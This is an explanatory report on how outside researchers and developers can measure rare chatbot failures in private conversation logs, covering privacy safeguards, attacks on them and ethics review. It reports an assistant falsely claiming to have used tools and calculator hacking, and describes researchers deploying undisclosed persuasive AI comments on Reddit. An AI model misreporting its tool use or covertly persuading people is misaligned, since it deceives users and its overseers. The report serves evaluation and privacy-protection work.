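A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations. The lawyers in the New York Times case hold a sample of that size, but they can't use it to measure how often ChatGPT gives bad answers about suicide, because the protective order restricts the logs to the litigation. An expert witness may analyse them, but only on questions relevant to the case, and the side that hires the expert decides which ones to ask. Parties normally have to return or destroy confidential evidence when a case ends, so other researchers couldn't check the analysis afterwards.

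Researchers also can't sue just to get data. They would need a legal claim against the developer, and the conversations would have to be relevant to it. Even with a claim, the process is slow and expensive. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times, although that includes a separate case against Perplexity.

Researchers can read what becomes public, such as judgments, expert reports and exhibits that the court hasn't sealed. Some lawsuits over suicides are useful because the family has the user's chats and quotes them in the complaint. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in August 2025, reproduces parts of his conversations with ChatGPT before his death. Clinicians could use such passages to write the grader's instructions for case (b), or to check that the grader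 recognises a dangerous answer late in a long conversation. The family's lawyers chose the passages to win a case, so the rest of the conversation may look different.

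## Letting outsiders analyse conversations they may not read

Donated chats and court exhibits can't show how often an assistant fails across all its users. The university and the nonprofit in the invented study need the developer's records to measure this. A developer may allow an analysis of those records but refuse to let outsiders read them. The table lists the main arrangements, from least to most revealing.

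| Access | What outsiders can measure | What can leak | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Whatever the developer chose to count | Facts about small groups | The sample, the grader, the counting and the choice of what to publish |
| Submitted questions with grouped answers | Common topics and behaviours of the outsiders' choosing | Facts about small groups, and private details that survive in written descriptions | The sample, the grader's answers and the developer's reasons for removing results |
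| Code sent to the data | Rates and margins of error, using the outsiders' own grader | Private details hidden in the results, by accident or on purpose | That the data are complete and the code ran unchanged |
| A secure research environment | Almost anything in the de-identified records, including surprises | Whatever a researcher remembers or recognises | That the records are complete |
| Supervised reading of raw chats | Whether a flag is correct and what the failure looks like | Everything in the chats they read | That the developer offered a fair selection |

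Each arrangement depends on the developer to supply all the relevant conversations, and outsiders can't easily notice gaps. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had prepared for researchers left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had found the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook published separately. The partners should ask for a similar cross-check, such as daily conversation totals from a system the study team doesn't run.

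Published aggregate statistics can cover sensitive subjects and customers. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automated classifiers over conversations without human review. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) did much the same with ChatGPT Enterprise and linked each company's total usage to its financial results, so some research on business traffic is possible. But nobody in either study compared the classifiers' labels with the messages, so the error rate can only be estimated from other data.

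### How Anthropic Insights works

A study with Anthropic Insights, the former Clio, has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. **Questions.** Claude reads each conversation and answers a set of questions that the researchers wrote, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user at any point. An ordinary program can answer simple ones, such as how many messages the user sent.
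3. **Grouping.** The system tallies numerical and multiple-choice answers. It turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then sorts neighbouring answers into groups.
4. **Minimum group sizes.** The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. **Written descriptions.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. A further automated check removes descriptions that contain private information.

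*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, includes an example that shows how much detail is lost through summarising and grouping. A WildChat user wanted a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarised this as a request for a social media caption about digital marketing for small businesses. The system then put it in a group about writing "engaging social media captions for diverse topics". An analyst would see only the group's title, description and size.

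For case (a), where the assistant falsely claims to have used a tool, the partners should ask yes-or-no questions rather than open-ended ones. Claude could judge whether the assistant claims to have searched the web in each conversation, and a program could count the searches in the tool record. Conversations with a claim but no search are suspected failures. If the developer's system can count tool calls and the number of suspected failures exceeds the minimum group size, the partners learn that number without seeing the conversations. They have to trust Claude's answers, however, and in a study of Claude the developer's model is grading itself.

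### What the 2024 validation covered

The published accuracy figures for this system date from 2024. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics and tested whether the system could recover the topics. It got 94% right, against 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects it got 84%, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. In a separate review, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in the groups the system had assigned them to.

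One reason for caution is that the system ran on older Claude models at the time. A more serious reason is that the tests concerned the topic of a conversation. Anthropic warns that the tests did not validate questions asking Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures for such questions. Most questions in a safety evaluation are of this kind, and case (b), bad answers to users who mention suicide, requires both judgements.

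In one related test in the 2024 work, Claude rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, so it ordered the conversations much as people did. But a misbehaviour rate depends on the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, and a grader that rated every conversation one point too high would have the same rank correlation.

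Grouped results are more reliable for common activities. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) analysed individual Claude conversations, then repeated the analysis using only Clio's groups. The results were similar for many questions, such as the share of use from each type of occupation.

### The privacy test at Imperial College London

Before Anthropic published the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from those results. It gave the lab the group descriptions it was about to publish and a threat model, which is a written account of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do.

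The attacker in this threat model is the "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator. The intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic assumed that the intruder also has the most capable AI models and knows exactly how the system and the study work. The intruder succeeds by linking a named person to a conversation or learning a sensitive fact about them. Exposing a small group, such as a local religious congregation, or revealing a company's unannounced plans also counts as success.

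The intruder doesn't always have to narrow a result to one person to do harm. Anthropic gives the example of a group of conversations that someone has traced to twenty real people. Tracing them does little harm if the conversations are about swimming, but much more if they are about how to end a relationship.

The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. According to Anthropic, they identified no users and found no breach of the threat model. They did recognise a popular open-source project, because many unrelated people had used the same tool and some of its distinctive wording had survived in a group's description. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since nobody could link the project's use to a person, a small group or an organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, change how Claude writes the descriptions,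 and try the testers' method on future releases.

The test is good evidence that a stranger would struggle to identify anyone from these particular results, but weaker evidence about people who already know a user. Anthropic's intruder can find out only what a member of the public could, whereas the EDPB wants controllers to consider friends and family too. A husband who knows his wife's illness, job and writing habits could identify her much more easily than a stranger could.

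Anthropic also assumed that nobody would plant conversations to influence the results. It considers this possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling period or the questions in advance, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and pass several reviews. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system on invented medical chats and found that its layered protections could fail against a determined attacker who already knew a little about the target. They argue that the Imperial test doesn't rule out such an attack, and that giving outside researchers access adds people with a motive to try it.

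The local test does not show that the attack would work against a random sample of Claude's very large traffic. But a researcher who designs a study knows its questions, so one of Anthropic's obstacles to the attack doesn't apply to that researcher or anyone they tell. The partners can restore some of the protection by letting the developer choose the sampling period and keep it secret until the study ends. They should also commission a test in which the attacker may plant conversations.

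### Recovering a suppressed count

Dropping small groups doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, in which Claude has rated each user's frustration as low, medium or high. The published results put 70% at low and 29% at medium, and leave out high because too few users were in that category. Since the three categories cover every conversation, anyone can subtract:

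100 − 70 − 29 = 1

Anthropic doesn't regard revealing that one conversation was rated high for frustration as a privacy harm unless it leads to a fact about an identifiable person, which it usually won't. The risk is greater if the group is narrow and someone knows who is in it. If 100 employees of one firm took part in a trial, their manager might well guess which one was frustrated.

The usual remedy is to hide a second category or merge two, for example by reporting 70% low and 30% medium or high. Rounding also helps if it is coarse enough. All of these remedies remove detail that a safety study may need, because a category with only one conversation may be the failure the study was designed to count.

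### The clean room in OpenAI's 2025 study

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT used a different method to keep its researchers from seeing the text. According to Harvard's summary, the study drew on about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and the researchers saw only the labels that AI classifiers gave the messages for topic and purpose.

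The researchers also wanted to compare how people in different jobs used ChatGPT. That meant combining the labels with employment data, which could easily have identified people. They used a data clean room, in which an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries. The clean room gave results only for groups of at least 100 users, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports.

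A clean room is well suited to comparing groups. The partners could use one to find out whether the assistant makes more false claims to older users or to people in certain jobs, without giving anyone a file of ages and chats. It also puts the data with a third party, so users don't have to rely entirely on the researchers' good behaviour. But analyses must be approved in advance, which makes surprising results hard to follow up. The vendor also can't correct a mistaken label, so if the classifier misses half the failures, the results will be precise but cover only the half it found.

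### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Minimum group sizes are rules of thumb, whereas differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The developer enforces this limit by adding random noise, which makes the results slightly inaccurate in a controlled way.

Suppose two datasets are identical except that one of them includes an extra conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

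Pr[*M*(first dataset) is in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(second dataset) is in *E*] + δ

and the same is true with the datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often zero. With ε = 0.04, including a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.04. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. With ε = 16 it is almost nine million, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

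This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, which is the main advantage over Anthropic's approach. Tamkin and colleagues decided against such a guarantee because it is difficult to apply to a system that writes rich descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) addressed this difficulty in *Urania*, a Google system similar to Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms the groups, measures their sizes and counts their most common keywords. The language model then writes each description from the keywords, without access to the conversations.

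Adding noise to protect privacy made the system miss many topics. Without noise, it captured 91% of the topics that an ordinary version found. With the weakest privacy setting it captured 72%, and with the strongest only 8%, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Slightly tightening the weakest setting removed only 11% of the groups but more than a third of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is a serious defect for an evaluator looking for unforeseen failures.

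Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about generating and editing images. The researchers kept the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04 and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They could describe popular uses, but the noise was too great to compare precisely the language in different categories of prompt.

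Counting one type of failure, defined in advance, is much easier than discovering topics. Adding or removing a conversation changes the count by at most one, so the developer can protect the conversations by adding noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about 1.4/ε. Suppose a sample contains nine failures. With ε = 1, the noise is typically about 1.4, less than the uncertainty of about three from random sampling. With ε = 0.04, the noise is typically about 35, too large to distinguish nine failures from none. A count of 500 would be usable at either setting.

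Each further question uses up part of the privacy guarantee. If the partners count 20 kinds of failure and split a total ε of 1 equally, each count gets only 0.05 and the typical noise rises to 28. The noise can be lower if each conversation can fall into only one category. The partners should therefore decide which few counts matter most before they see any results, and give those counts most of the total ε.

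Both Google systems protect single conversations, but people usually have many. If a user has 50 conversations in the sample, their guarantee is 50 times weaker, so an ε of 0.04 becomes 2 and the factor rises from 1.04 to 7.4. The partners can avoid this by sampling only one conversation per user.

In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, Urania resisted their attack better than Clio, though not completely at weak privacy settings. Kairouz is also an author of Urania, so a comparison by a separate team would be useful. Differential privacy protects only what the developer publishes. It doesn't limit what the developer's staff can see, and it can't correct a bad grader.

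### Code sent to the data and secure enclaves

An evaluator that wants to use its own grader can send the grader's code to the developer. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, works this way. Researchers write and test their code on dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The system also publishes a record of the code researchers run, so others can see if someone has tried twenty analyses and reported only one.

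WildChat could serve as the dummy data for a study of chats. The evaluator would build its grader on WildChat, and the developer would run the grader on the private conversations and return the counts. This lets the evaluator decide what counts as a failure. Someone must still check the results before they leave the developer, because a program could encode a sentence from a chat in what looks like a table of numbers.

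A secure research environment lets researchers work with the records directly. The UK's Office for National Statistics runs one for official data. Accredited researchers analyse de-identified records on its systems and can't take anything away until staff have checked it. In a similar environment for chats, researchers could follow up unexpected patterns and read the text around them, so they would learn far more than from grouped answers.

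They would also see private matters, even if software had carefully removed the names. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories that is separate from OpenAI's study, acknowledges that no automatic method reliably removes every life event, workplace or relative that could identify someone. Its team offers academics a subset of the data under an agreement that bans re-identification and redistribution. A secure environment also makes redistribution physically harder, because the researcher never has a file to pass on.

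An evaluator that sends code to the developer may want to keep its grader secret, so that the developer can't train a model to satisfy it, while the developer wants to keep the chats secret. A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't normally read them. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, which lets both sides check that it is the program they agreed on. The enclave would run the grader on the chats and release only the agreed counts.

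The nonprofit OpenMined tested enclaves for outside AI evaluation in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used a small public model and harmless test questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions. It showed that the arrangement can work technically, but it didn't involve user conversations or anything close to the volume of a log study. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves, often with physical access to the machine, so it would be sensible to run the study on hardware that neither partner controls.

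An enclave can't show that the developer loaded the right conversations. The developer could reduce this doubt by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's logs before it learns what the evaluator will ask. Logs changed after that would no longer match the fingerprint, so the evaluator could check that nobody had removed awkward chats in response to its questions. The evaluator still couldn't detect chats left out before the fingerprint was made.

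### Why privacy thresholds hide rare failures

The protections that work best for ordinary research remove the results that a safety evaluation most needs. Each team of outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot had a sample of roughly 250,000 conversations. In a sample of that size, a minimum group size of 100 hides anything rarer than one in 2,500. The table applies GPT-5.4's rates in ordinary use to a sample of 250,000, counting one answer per conversation. The actual minimum may differ, and systems often count users as well as conversations.

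| Failure | Expected cases in 250,000 conversations | Sample needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 517 | 48,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 88 | 284,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 9 | 2.7 million |
| A failure that occurs once in 200,000 answers | 1 | 20 million |

Case (a) would probably meet the threshold, but case (b) would not. On the guesses in the earlier plan, the sample would contain ten bad answers for case (b), too few for the system to report. A larger sample would solve this, but the developer would have to process several million private conversations to get a group of a hundred, which would be big enough to report. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums is good for privacy but makes this problem worse.

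The subtraction that reveals one frustrated user can also reveal how many answers were bad. If the developer published exact counts for all the acceptable answers, the partners could subtract them from the total and learn that ten were bad. A privacy reviewer would consider that number a leak, but it is also the number the evaluator was hired to find. The subtraction wouldn't work if the developer published whole percentages, because ten in 250,000 is 0.004%.

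Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A separate version for Anthropic's own safety work has no minimum group sizes and no automated privacy check on descriptions. By using this version and reading flagged conversations, authorised staff found a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

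That is a reasonable way to run a safety team, but it leaves outsiders at a disadvantage. An evaluator that gets only the research version has a tool that Anthropic itself considers too restrictive for safety investigations. It also can't check the grader, since even the 2024 accuracy figures depended on staff reading 200 real conversations.

### Who could read the flagged chats

A workable compromise is to let software process the full sample, have a few people read a small part of it, and release only numbers. The developer's staff should not be the only readers, because they would be checking a result that could embarrass their employer. Evaluator staff working alone would lack the technical knowledge to interpret tool records and would worry the developer's lawyers. The partners could therefore appoint one reader from each side for case (a). Case (b) needs two clinicians who work for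 neither side and already have a professional duty of confidentiality.

The readers would work under these controls:

1. **Selection.** The evaluator chooses at random which flagged chats to read, along with some unflagged ones. The developer can't steer the readers towards easy cases.
2. **Excerpts.** Readers start with only the passage that matters, and the system records each request for more of the chat.
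3. **Place.** The readers use a locked-down computer on the developer's premises, with no internet connection, phones or means of copying text.
4. **Recognition.** A reader who thinks they know someone in a chat stops at once and passes it to a colleague.
5. **Labels.** Two readers label each chat separately, without seeing the grader's answer or each other's. Only the labels leave the room.
6. **Storage.** The developer seals the set of chats for a fixed period in case of a dispute, and then deletes it.

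The evaluator should also add some invented conversations with known failures before the grader runs. If the grader flags only 30 of 50, the partners know that it misses many failures or that something removed some of the conversations before they reached it. The partners should list the invented conversations separately so they can remove them before calculating the rate.

For case (a), this means each reader gets about 150 short excerpts. The clinicians in case (b) need longer ones, which intrude much more on users' privacy. If the developer has promised that its staff won't read raw chats, as Anthropic has for research with Clio, it must first resolve the conflict with that promise.

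When the partners publish, they should apply the minimum group size to descriptions and detailed breakdowns but not to the main count, which they have defined in advance. A count of ten bad answers in 250,000 conversations reveals almost nothing about anyone if outsiders don't know whose chats were in the sample, but adding that two of the answers went to teenagers in Wales might reveal something about those users. The partners should either publish the count once, without correcting it later for users who withdraw, or add noise with an ε of about 1.

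If the developer won't allow outside readers, its own staff can label the chats and the evaluator can check their work on the invented conversations. If nobody may read the flagged chats, the partners should report the result as the number of conversations that a grader flagged, not as a misbehaviour rate.

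## Ethics and institutional review

A lawful study can still treat people badly, so the partners also need an ethics committee to weigh the risks to users and decide whether users must consent. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) apply the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the federal regulation on research involving people. The current version dates from 2018 and protects patients and survey participants fairly well, but a study of a commercial chatbot can fall outside it.

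### When the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule covers research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A developer that studies its own users with its own money is therefore usually outside the rule, even if the study is risky. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for medical device research, whoever funds it, and Maryland requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rule.

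Most universities have their own policies requiring review of privately funded research. Duke University Health System (2026) covers research that its employees direct on its property, with some exceptions. Michigan State University warns that it may count as taking part in a study if a business or nonprofit pays it directly. A university therefore can't assume that developer funding exempts a study from review.

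HHS guidance on coded data recommends settling three questions in order.

**Is it research?** The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A developer's weekly count of false claims, done only to fix its product, probably doesn't qualify, but a university's published study of the same failure probably does. The definition excludes public health surveillance, including the tracking of injuries from consumer products, if a public health authority orders or authorises it. A health agency could therefore commission an evaluation like case (b), of bad answers to users who mention suicide, without the rule applying, even though the intrusion on users would be the same.

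**Does it involve human subjects?** A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Chats are private because people write them for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that nobody will publish them. In case (a), where the assistant falsely claims to have used a tool, the partners could argue that they are collecting information about the assistant, not a person. This argument is decent if readers see only the claim and the tool record, but poor if they see the whole conversation. It fails in case (b) because clinicians have to judge the user's state of mind.

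Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable only if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Data can therefore qualify as non-identifiable under the rule much more easily than it can qualify as anonymous under the EDPB's test. For example, a file of 50,000 coded chats could be personal data in Dublin but involve no human subjects in Boston. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), some commentators doubt that the definition still protects people, because AI makes re-identification easier. The rule requires agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years.

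Coded chats fall outside the definition if, for example, the developer agrees never to give the researchers the key while the users are alive. But HHS counts everyone who helps conduct the research as an investigator. A developer that only supplies the file is not an investigator, but if its staff also analyse the results or co-write the paper, and they can use the key, the study involves human subjects. This applies to the invented study, because the developer is a full partner.

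Secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, is exempt if researchers record nothing that identifies the subjects, don't contact them and don't re-identify them. The exemption for surveys has the same wording about recording, and the University of Kentucky interprets it as allowing researchers to see identifiers if they don't write them down. Case (a) fits the secondary research exemption well. Case (b) may not, because a plan to help users in danger could require someone to identify and contact them.

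### When a university is engaged

A university has duties under the rule only if it is "engaged" in the research. HHS guidance from 2008, which the department still publishes, applies this test to non-exempt, HHS-funded studies. Universities often use the test for other research, and Michigan State typically applies it to exempt studies too.

| What the university's staff do | Is the university engaged? |
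|---|---|
| Receive an HHS grant for the study | Yes, even if others do all the work with subjects |
| Obtain identifiable chats for analysis | Yes |
| Read identifiable chats only while visiting the developer | No, if the developer is engaged and its IRB oversees the visitors |
| Receive coded chats and can't get the key | No |
| Help design the study, receive counts and co-write the paper | Probably not |

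The exception for visitors matters for the reading room described in the previous section. A developer without an IRB can't offer this exception, though it could hire a commercial board. Another exception, for auditing, covers people who check a study's records, so an evaluator can't use it just by calling its work an audit of the model.

The last row leaves a gap in ethics review. If the developer pays for everything and gives the university only counts, the rule does not cover the developer and the university may not be engaged, in which case no committee has to review the study. In Europe, the same university could be a joint controller with full legal liability. The partners should agree on one board to review the whole project. The rule already requires a single board for most federally funded studies at several US institutions, and it allows the same arrangement elsewhere.

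### Waiving consent

If a study is neither exempt nor outside the rule, the researchers need consent or a waiver. A board can waive consent only if five conditions are met, and case (b) tests all of them:

- **The research adds no more than minimal risk.** This means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The bad answer has already happened, so the added risk is a leak or a reader who recognises the user. A leak could cost someone a job or custody of a child, so the board has to judge whether the safeguards make one very unlikely.
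- **The study isn't practicable without a waiver.** The developer could message its users, so the partners can't claim that asking is impossible. They can argue that people who agree to share a chat about suicide differ from those who refuse, and that the request might itself cause distress.
- **Identifiable information is necessary, if the study uses it.** If coded excerpts would do, the partners have to use those.
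- **The waiver doesn't harm users' rights or welfare.** This is hard to show if the developer has promised that no human will read the chats.
- **Users get information afterwards where appropriate.** A general notice in the app is safer than a personal message, which a relative who shares the account might open.

The rule also has a less familiar option called broad consent, in which people agree in advance to future research of a described kind. If someone refuses broad consent, a board can't later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable information. A developer that adds a formal research question to its sign-up page should therefore expect to be unable to use the chats of anyone who answers no for research.

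### How UK and EU committees differ

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule that covers all publicly funded research. NHS research ethics committees review studies that involve NHS patients, as well as some other research specified by law. University committees review the rest under their own policies and funders' conditions. A British developer that studies its own customers often has no legal duty to consult either kind of committee.

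EU countries differ sharply in which studies need ethics review. Sweden requires approval from a state authority for research that uses sensitive personal data, including research by companies and studies that only analyse existing files. A random sample of 50,000 chats would contain such data and almost certainly need approval there. Denmark's committee law mainly covers health research and exempts most questionnaire and register studies that use no biological material. Case (b) might therefore need state approval in Sweden but no committee review in Denmark.

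European committees also treat ethical consent separately from the legal basis for using data. Even if the partners can rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR, a committee can still require them to ask users for consent first. They should apply to the committee before the lawyers finish the privacy notice, because the committee's conditions may change what the notice must include.

### A decision path for the three designs

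1. **Find the responsible board.** Federal money brings in the Common Rule, and a university brings in its own policy. If neither applies, the partners should hire an independent board.
2. **Ask whether the study changes what any user receives.** If it does, it is a live experiment and needs full review.
3. **Ask whether any investigator could readily identify a user.** If not, the board can confirm in writing that the study involves no human subjects. HHS recommends that researchers don't make this decision themselves.
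4. **Ask whether the investigators can avoid recording identities, contacting users and re-identifying them.** If so, the study probably qualifies for the secondary-research exemption.
5. **Otherwise, apply for review with consent or a waiver.** For some minimal-risk work, one experienced member can approve the study but can't reject it. Only the full board can do that.

| Design | Case (a): false claims about tools | Case (b): answers about suicide |
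|---|---|---|
| Log study | A finding of no human subjects, or an exemption | Full review with a waiver of consent |
| Replay study | As for a log study, if the tools are simulated | Full review, with attention to what the new answers reveal about users |
| Live experiment | Full review, perhaps with a waiver | Full review, consent in advance and independent monitoring |

Replaying a conversation through a new model is not an intervention, because no user sees the new answer. But the rule also covers research that generates identifiable private information, and the new model might infer a diagnosis the user never mentioned. The board should know who can read the new answers and when the developer will delete them.

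A live experiment manipulates the user's surroundings for research, which counts as an intervention under the rule. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments doesn't cover it, because that exemption requires adults to agree beforehand. Case (b) is also difficult because it needs a large sample. Suppose 10% of users in distress open a link to a crisis line, and the partners want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. They would need about 3,800 people in each group, so they would be experimenting on about 7,600 people in distress, some of whom would get the worse version.

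### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It withheld some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, then used software to count emotional words in the users' own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in PNAS in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, or about one word in a thousand.

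The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University's board decided that it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the two academics had seen only results. Yet the paper credits both academics with helping to design the research. The engagement test can therefore leave a study without a university board's review even when academics helped design it, and this study was a live experiment on nearly 700,000 people.

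After public protests, PNAS published an expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but said that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Reporters found that Facebook had added the word "research" to its policy four months after the experiment, which badly weakens the claim that users had agreed to the experiment. Law professor James Grimmelmann argued that a Maryland statute covered the experiment, but no court has ruled on that.

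A review board might well have approved Facebook's study. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer wrote that the risk was arguably minimal and that asking users first would have spoiled the result. That seems right for the average user, but a tiny average effect can hide a larger one among people with depression, which nobody measured. A board could have required Facebook to leave out minors and tell users afterwards without doing much harm to the science.

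### The University of Zurich's Reddit study

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the test, the researchers used a second model to infer each user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that user. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

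An ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The team ignored at least the last point by posting undisclosed AI comments, which the forum banned. It could do so because the committee's opinion was only advisory. According to the moderators, the team also switched from general to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. In its instructions to the model, the team falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

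The moderators made the study public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced a stricter review process, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had argued that covert persuasion by AI was an important enough subject to justify breaking the forum's rules. The subject is important, but they could have recruited volunteers who knew that some of the comments might come from a machine, although the test would have been less natural.

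Ethics approval for a study of a deployed model should be binding. Under the Common Rule, researchers must report changes to the board and wait for approval, unless a change removes an immediate danger to a subject. In the hypothetical study, adding a grader that infers users' mental health from earlier chats would need approval, even if the sample stayed the same.

### OpenAI, MIT and the use of two standards

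In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a study of usage logs with a trial whose participants had consented. For the log study, OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading the conversations. It also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months, and linked survey answers from over 4,000 users to their internal account identifiers.

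*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers gave 981 participants different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. OpenAI and MIT obtained approval for the trial through WCG, a commercial ethics board. Because the participants had consented, the researchers could also study the text and audio of their 31,857 conversations.

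Dividing the work this way is sensible because neither study design could replace the other. The platform analysis found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and a trial of about a thousand volunteers would include few such people.

The abstract mentions ethics approval only for the trial. OpenAI had no general duty to seek it for the platform analysis, which changed nothing for users. But that analysis attached labels such as loneliness and dependence to individual accounts. A university's ethics board would have wanted to review the same work if it used identifiable records. Automating the analysis spares users the embarrassment of having people read their conversations, but the labels could still leak.

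OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which used a clean room to keep job records away from the researchers, reports approval from Harvard's IRB. That is better than relying on the company's terms alone. But readers can't tell from an approval number whether the board decided the study involved no human subjects, granted an exemption or waived consent, and these decisions mean different things. The partners should publish the board's finding and its reasons.

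### The trial in Penda Health's clinics

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested an assistant called AI Consult in 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The assistant, built on an OpenAI model, checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. The team randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it, and the study covered 39,849 patient visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

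The team needed and obtained approval from a Kenyan ethics committee, because a wrong suggestion could have led to the wrong medicine. The clinician always made the final decision, which limited the risk. A consumer assistant has no clinician between the model and the user, so a live experiment in case (b) needs stronger protections than this one did.

The comparison group raises a less obvious problem, because the software also assessed those visits but hid its warnings. Some patients may therefore have received poor treatment even though the software had produced a correct warning. The defence is that they got the clinic's usual care and nobody yet knew whether the warnings helped. That defence weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up, so the protocol for any live experiment should state how strong the evidence must be before the experiment stops and everyone gets the better version.

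### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

Supporters of relying on terms of service point out that companies change their products every day without asking anyone. If a developer may change how its model responds to distress for every user, it seems odd to forbid it from making the change for half of them and checking whether it helps. Meyer calls the opposite intuition the A/B illusion. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, she and her colleagues found that participants often disapproved of comparing two policies even though they accepted either policy for everyone. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn dispute this reading. In their experiments, people disliked a corporate test about as much as they disliked its worst condition.

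Meyer's argument is a good reason to allow experiments, but it doesn't show that users consented to them. To consent, people have to know what they are agreeing to, and they rarely read the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms included handing over their first-born child, and 98% didn't notice the clause. Refusing can be difficult too. ETV Bharat's *AI Companies Use Deceptive Tactics To Block Data Opt-Outs, Study Finds* (2026) reports on an audit of 38 companies by the privacy group EPIC, which found that Google, Meta and OpenAI didn't clearly link to their forms for opting out of data sharing. The audit covered the sale and sharing of data, not research, but in both cases an opt-out that users can't find is poor evidence that they agreed.

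Terms of service also don't meet the Common Rule's formal requirements for informed consent. Researchers must begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part, and must tell people that they can stop without losing benefits. They can't ask people to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence, whereas companies usually try to limit their liability in their terms.

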